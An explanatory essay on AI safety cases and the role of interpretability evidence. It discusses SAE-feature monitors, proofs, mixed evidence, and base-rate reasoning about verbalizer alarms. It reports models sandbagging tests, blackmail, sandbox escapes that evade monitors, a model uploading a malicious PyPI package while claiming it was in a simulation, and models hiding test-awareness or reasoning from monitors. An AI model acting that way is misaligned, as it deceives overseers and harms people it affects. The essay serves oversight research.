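A developer has to decide whether to release a model even though nobody can list every form a hidden goal might take. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their policies for these decisions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. One dispute about AI safety cases is whether they may include interpretability claims that nobody can verify.

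### From a claim to its rebuttals

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "this model will not copy its own weights to an outside server." An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, such as that the model lacks the skill to get past the server's defences and that a monitor would stop it if it tried. Evidence supports each smaller claim. A log of failed break-ins during testing, for example, might support the claim about skill. A rebuttal gives a reason the argument could be wrong, such as that the model might have failed those tests on purpose. The developer has to answer the rebuttal, perhaps by training the model on successful break-ins and showing that it still fails.

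Developers sometimes present evidence for a safety claim without explaining why it supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI framework for doing this with the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. They also object that AI developers tend to call a finished model safe because they could find nothing wrong with it. Aircraft makers run tests too, but they base their argument for safety on the design decisions they made throughout development.

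In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The developer describes the whole system and where it will run, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the weights. It then divides the system into parts, such as an agent together with the monitor that reads its output. It estimates the risk of an unacceptable outcome from each part, then considers what the parts could do together. The case succeeds if the estimated probability of catastrophe over a set period is below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

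The people who write a safety case have little incentive to look for rebuttals to it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want outside experts to write an opposing "risk case", so that a regulator can weigh the two as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues are doubtful because the British defence ministry has reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases.

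Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond. Someone might believe the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). Interpretability can support a control argument by catching dangerous plans before the model acts on them, and a trustworthiness argument by showing that the model isn't faking good behaviour. The table gives their ratings for these uses and some alternatives.

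| Argument | Ready to use | Greatest possible strength | Suits very capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, to catch dangerous plans | weak to moderate | strong | strong |
| Interpretability, to rule out faked good behaviour | weak to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Reading written reasoning, to catch dangerous plans | strong | strong | moderate |
| Formal proof | weak | strong | strong |

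The ratings date from March 2024, and newer evidence weakens the one for written reasoning. Clymer and colleagues thought models might struggle with dangerous tasks unless they wrote out their plans. In recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

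Interpretability is rated "strong" for catching plans only in principle. The argument depends on the claim that no dangerous reasoning happens anywhere in the model, and Clymer and colleagues note that a tool's resolution may be too low to detect it. One good finding can establish that a model is reasoning deceptively, but a claim that it isn't depends on everything the tool could have missed.

### A monitor built on SAE features

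*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024), a post on an Anthropic blog, gives a more detailed example. ASL-4 is Anthropic's label for models that could, for instance, do AI research or spread copies of themselves without human help. In the interpretability sketch, developers use SAEs or similar tools to find features "of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor them while the model is in use. If one of these features activates, the session is reviewed in detail. If they activate more than a handful of times, the developer goes back to a weaker model. The case depends on the claim that the model can't sabotage the company or undermine oversight without this monitoring detecting it.

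The evidence comes from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Suppose deleting feature F stops one of them from sabotaging its task. This shows that this model needed F, but the safety case depends on the much stronger claim that no sabotage can happen without F. A commenter on the sketch objected that an unknown combination of features, or a mechanism that features don't describe well, might also produce sabotage. Anthropic's later finding that only one of several "desperation" features drove blackmail also shows how easily a monitor could watch the wrong feature.

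Another commenter was more hopeful, but only if two demanding conditions were met. The same feature would have to be necessary across a varied and realistic set of model organisms, and researchers would have to find it with very little searching through the misbehaviour itself. The commenter would then be more than 80% confident of catching any particular attempt, which would cut the risk more than fivefold if the developer also shut the model down.

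The sketch uses only three model organisms. A monitor that works on a fraction p of misaligned models will pass all three tests with probability p³, so one that works on only 37% of them would pass about 5% of the time. Three successes therefore only just rule out, at the usual 95% level, a monitor that would miss almost two-thirds of misaligned models. Even this conclusion assumes that the three model organisms are typical of the models that matter.

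In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asks how anyone would find the right features. Researchers usually label a feature from texts that activate it, but a feature of high concern should almost never activate on harmless text. The rollback rule also requires an extremely low rate of false alarms. At one false alarm per 100,000 sessions, a model used in a million sessions would produce about ten, and the developer would have to withdraw it even though nothing was wrong.

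Grosse states plainly that none of the sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

### Admitting only proof

One response to these weaknesses is to stop accepting this kind of evidence and require proof instead. Tests only sample situations, and a capable model could detect tests and behave well only during them. A proof covers every input in its stated set, so it holds whether or not the model can recognise tests. Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only reliable way to control very capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out what a guarantee would require: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification.

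The usual objection to proofs, that they take too much work, is getting weaker. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, but Anthropic's Frontier Red Team argues in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that language models now make such proofs practical for far more software. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a separate program checks every step. This is a great advantage over a free-text explanation, where the only automatic check is a reconstructor that trained alongside the verbalizer.

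However, software proofs concern properties that programmers already know how to state, such as never reading outside the memory a program owns. Nobody has agreed on a formal specification of "not deceptive". One could try to write it with a probe p, which reads an activation h(x) and estimates the probability that the model believes a statement s:

for all x in B: if the model asserts s, then p(h(x), s) ≥ ½

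Here B is the set of inputs that the proof covers. Such a proof for a large model would show that the model never asserts anything the probe scores as disbelieved. It would not show that the probe measures belief, which only experiments can support. The model could also satisfy the specification and still mislead people with true statements or by leaving out an important fact.

Clymer and colleagues knew of no formal property that would show a model is trustworthy. They expect the weakest point of any formal argument to be whether its assumptions hold in the real world. Compact proofs, moreover, have worked only on toy networks. If a safety case for a current frontier model admitted only proofs, it could include almost nothing about the model's reasoning.

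Someone who holds the strict view can accept all this and conclude that developers shouldn't deploy such models, or should prove claims about the software that confines them. "This program can't open a network connection" is a precise claim, and the confinement of current models could be stronger. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. A proof could close some of the software gaps that make such escapes possible, but it couldn't stop a model from persuading an engineer to let it out.

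### Weighing several fallible sources

Most working safety cases combine different kinds of evidence, and many interpretability researchers think this is the best anyone will manage. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said in the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that there was no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want". His 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argued for treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the DeepMind team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems where experiments can measure progress. Nanda describes these problems in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*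 as testable stand-ins for the main challenges of AI safety.

The argument for allowing safety cases to use evidence short of proof is that partial checks are still useful. If three monitors each miss 40% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same action only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). Rejecting each monitor because it isn't a proof would leave the developer without this protection.

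In its risk reports, Anthropic tries to argue this way at length. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a catastrophe. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) recalls that the work took six months and required information from hundreds of people. The work also exposed practical constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

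Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, separates the risk into two factors:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

For the first factor, Anthropic uses its alignment audit, staff experience with the model, checks of the training data, and the record of earlier models. For the second, it uses the design and measured performance of its monitoring and security. Anthropic counts the "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models as additional reassurance, on top of arguments that mostly concern behaviour.

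The evidence for the chance of an attempt is not entirely separate from the evidence for the chance of success, because Anthropic uses its tests of the model's ability to act covertly in both estimates. With invented numbers, a 2% chance of an attempt and a 5% chance of success give a risk of 0.1%. If the model is better at hiding than those tests indicate, both numbers are too low. Raising them to 10% and 30% gives 3%, thirty times as high. Any safety case that multiplies probabilities needs to identify the evidence it uses more than once.

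Some of the accepted evidence is also very weak. Anthropic says that it caught many faulty training environments before using them, but it has not measured how many it missed. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluation organisation METR, examined a claim in an earlier Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had based that claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had saturated most relevant tests. If such evidence is accepted, it seems inconsistent to exclude a replicated steering experiment because it falls short of proof.

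Developers can at least revise a mixed safety case when the evidence changes. Anthropic called the alignment risk "very low" in April 2026. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised the assessment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about recent incidents. The 186-page report behind that change also includes a more formal model of misalignment risk, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Critics can fairly reply that the earlier estimate must have been less secure than it sounded.

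*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different objection. It argues that when a field judges its tools by practical results, those results displace understanding, and that NLAs deliver neither. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the verbalizer can invent the thinking that an auditor wants to monitor. There is no obvious rule for how much weight a mixed safety case should give such a source.

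### Alarms without clearance

Under an asymmetric rule, someone has to investigate an alarming free-text explanation, but neither reassuring text nor an absence of alarming text counts as evidence of safety.

Invented numbers show why this might be sensible. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under audit have a dangerous hidden goal. A verbalizer flags 60% of the models that have one and 4% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models:

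| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No hidden goal | 36 | 864 | 900 |
| Share with a hidden goal | 62.5% | 4.4% | 10% |

A flag raises the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 62.5%, which is more than enough to justify an investigation. The absence of a flag lowers it from 10% to only 4.4%. If a regulator required a probability below 0.1% based on this tool alone, the tool would have to detect more than 99% of hidden goals at the same false-alarm rate.

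The asymmetry comes from the tool's detection and false-positive rates, not from its use of English. A tool that flagged 99% of models with hidden goals and half of all harmless ones would have the opposite asymmetry. The absence of a flag would lower the probability of a hidden goal to about 0.2%, while a flag would raise it only to 18%. If researchers established that a verbalizer had rates like these, the absence of a flag would be substantial evidence against a hidden goal. The base rate also matters. With a prior of 1%, a flag from the original tool would raise the probability to just 13%.

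Nobody knows the true detection and false-alarm rates for deployed models. In one exercise, Anthropic had a person and an automated auditing agent examine three models trained to commit sabotage and two harmless ones. They identified all three sabotage models and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This result is encouraging, but by the same calculation as before, it is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%. The exercise provides even less information about false alarms, since a method that wrongly flagged three-quarters of harmless models would still clear both about 6% of the time. Anthropic limits its conclusion to models that are overtly trying to sabotage the company.

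Another reason for the asymmetry doesn't depend on the rates. Researchers can use an alarm to decide what to look for, as when mentions of Russian led them to the faulty training data, but silence gives them no such lead. Anthropic itself points out that nobody can directly check whether an NLA explanation is accurate, since nobody knows what the activation encodes. Researchers investigating an alarm can instead look for evidence elsewhere.

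The alarm can also be about the evidence in the safety case itself. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found signs, in about 29% of Mythos Preview's behavioural test transcripts, that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. Even if "suspected" is too strong a word, the finding is a good reason to give less weight to the model's good behaviour on those tests.

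Reassuring text is more dangerous to a safety case than alarming text. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was on the real internet, and considers the model's actions consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model still took offensive actions. An auditor who accepted "this is only a simulation" as an honest mistake would have been too lenient. The claim appeared in a chain of thought, not an NLA explanation, but an NLA explanation that reported the same belief would be no better a reason for leniency.

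A defender of the mixed view can correctly object that the asymmetric rule wastes information when a tool's rates are known. In the table, for example, silence cuts the probability by more than half. But nobody has measured these rates for current verbalizers, and a developer who wants to release a model has a strong incentive to assume a high detection rate.

### Shared blind spots and training against the tool

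Several weak tools can together clear a model if they make different mistakes. In the invented example, a second tool with the same rates and independent errors would miss 16 of the 40 hidden goals that the first one missed. If neither tool flagged a model, the probability that it had a hidden goal would fall to 1.9%. With six such tools and no flags, the probability would be below 0.1%.

However, interpretability tools often share blind spots. An NLA and an SAE that read the same layer will both miss a goal that leaves no trace there. If the second tool misses 36 of the 40, the probability when neither tool detects a goal is 4.2%, compared with 4.4% for one tool. The second tool adds almost nothing, although a safety case could list it as a separate source of evidence.

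False alarms can coincide too. Two independent flags would raise the probability that a model has hidden goals to 96%. But if both verbalizers learned from the same model's summaries and picked up the same habit of describing unusual but harmless behaviour as scheming, they would both flag the same 36 harmless models. If their correct detections were still independent, they would agree on only 36 of the 100 models with hidden goals, so two flags would mean a probability of 50%. That is lower than after a single flag, because the second verbalizer would repeat all of the first one's false alarms but only some of its correct detections.

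Training a model against the tool does the most damage. Suppose the developer penalises flags until no model gets one. Of the 60 hidden goals that the tool used to detect, training removes 20 and teaches the models to hide the other 40. All 1,000 models now pass, including 80 with hidden goals: these 40 and another 40 that the tool never detected. Training has reduced the number of models with hidden goals by 20, but a model that passes now has an 8% chance of having one, up from 4.4%, and the tool can no longer detect the 40 that it would have caught before.

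For this reason, one of Grosse's precautions for all three sketches is that developers should not train on the features a safety case relies on. Such training may sometimes be worth the loss of evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) considers process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers. This might make models safer but their written reasoning less useful to a monitor, and the Forum, an industry body, leaves open which effect matters more. A developer that accepts this loss should stop citing the written reasoning as evidence of safety. Developers can also train against their own evidence by accident, for instance by repeatedly adjusting the training until the audit finds no problems.

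### Current practice

Anthropic's advice on NLAs comes closest to the asymmetric view, since its researchers treat explanations as leads to check by other means. Lindsey reports that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks fully to work likely to improve safety within 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Free-text explanations suit this work fairly well because investigators can check them against the logs and altered files an incident leaves. Investigators have no such record when they try to predict whether a model that has done nothing wrong will misbehave next month.

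Anthropic's practice isn't strictly asymmetric, though, because it also counted white-box work on recent models as reassurance. That work included more than free text, and Anthropic gave it little weight, but using it as reassurance still requires a detection rate.

AISI has concentrated on the sources of evidence that interpretability is meant to supplement. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how AI systems could become harder to audit and monitor. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had tested frontier models before their release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Recent models can leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands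 of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this unprompted.

Chain-of-thought monitoring still works. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor that reads the chain of thought does better than one that sees only actions, and that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI argues that oversight matters more because alignment is unsolved. Activation tools can't necessarily replace chain-of-thought monitoring, because researchers often check those tools against what a model writes and does, and this check becomes less useful as written reasoning becomes less informative.

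No British regulator currently requires a choice between the three views. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to help develop best practice that could later inform technical standards, not to impose requirements on developers. It also says the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, which would make a precise standard hard to write.

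### What evidence would change minds

Much of the dispute over proof depends on whether anyone can specify the dangerous property. A convincing specification would separate honest from deceptive models in a blind test, where one team trains the models and another knows only the specification. It would also have to keep working after the first team learned the specification and tried to evade it. Success would strengthen the strict view far more than another drop in the cost of software proofs. If proposed specifications kept failing this test, supporters of proof would have good reason to concentrate on sandboxes and access controls, which already have specifications.

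The mixed view depends on the tools making independent errors, which researchers could start measuring now. They could run every tool in a safety case on the same model organisms and publish which organisms each tool missed. If the misses rarely overlapped, the combined error rate would be close to the product of the individual rates. A large overlap would mean that the safety case had counted the same evidence several times.

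Before giving up the asymmetric rule, an auditor would want the tool to have a high detection rate on models that nobody had built for it. In the invented example, clearance required more than 99% detection. To support that rate at the 95% level, the tool would have to detect more than 330 different misaligned models without a miss, compared with the three in Grosse's sketch. The models would also have to differ in how they became misaligned, since 330 versions of one training recipe would mostly test whether the tool detects misalignment produced by that recipe.

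Model organisms may still differ from models that become misaligned by accident, and real incidents are the best available check on this. A developer could mix stored activations from sessions where a model misbehaved with activations from uneventful sessions, then give them to auditors who don't know which are which. If the explanations identified the bad sessions before the harmful action, and did so better than a monitor with only the transcript, the case for relying on free text would be much stronger. If they missed the bad sessions or described them in reassuring terms, developers should give even less weight to an absence of warnings in free text.

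The parties also disagree about what should happen when a safety case fails. A rule that admits only proof gives developers a reason to build systems they can prove more about if a failed case can stop a release. If the developer will release the model anyway, the rule mostly makes the safety case shorter and less informative. So far, Anthropic's published reports have raised the stated risk by a level as evidence of incidents came in. A release delayed because of weak interpretability evidence would be better evidence that the standard of proof makes a practical difference.
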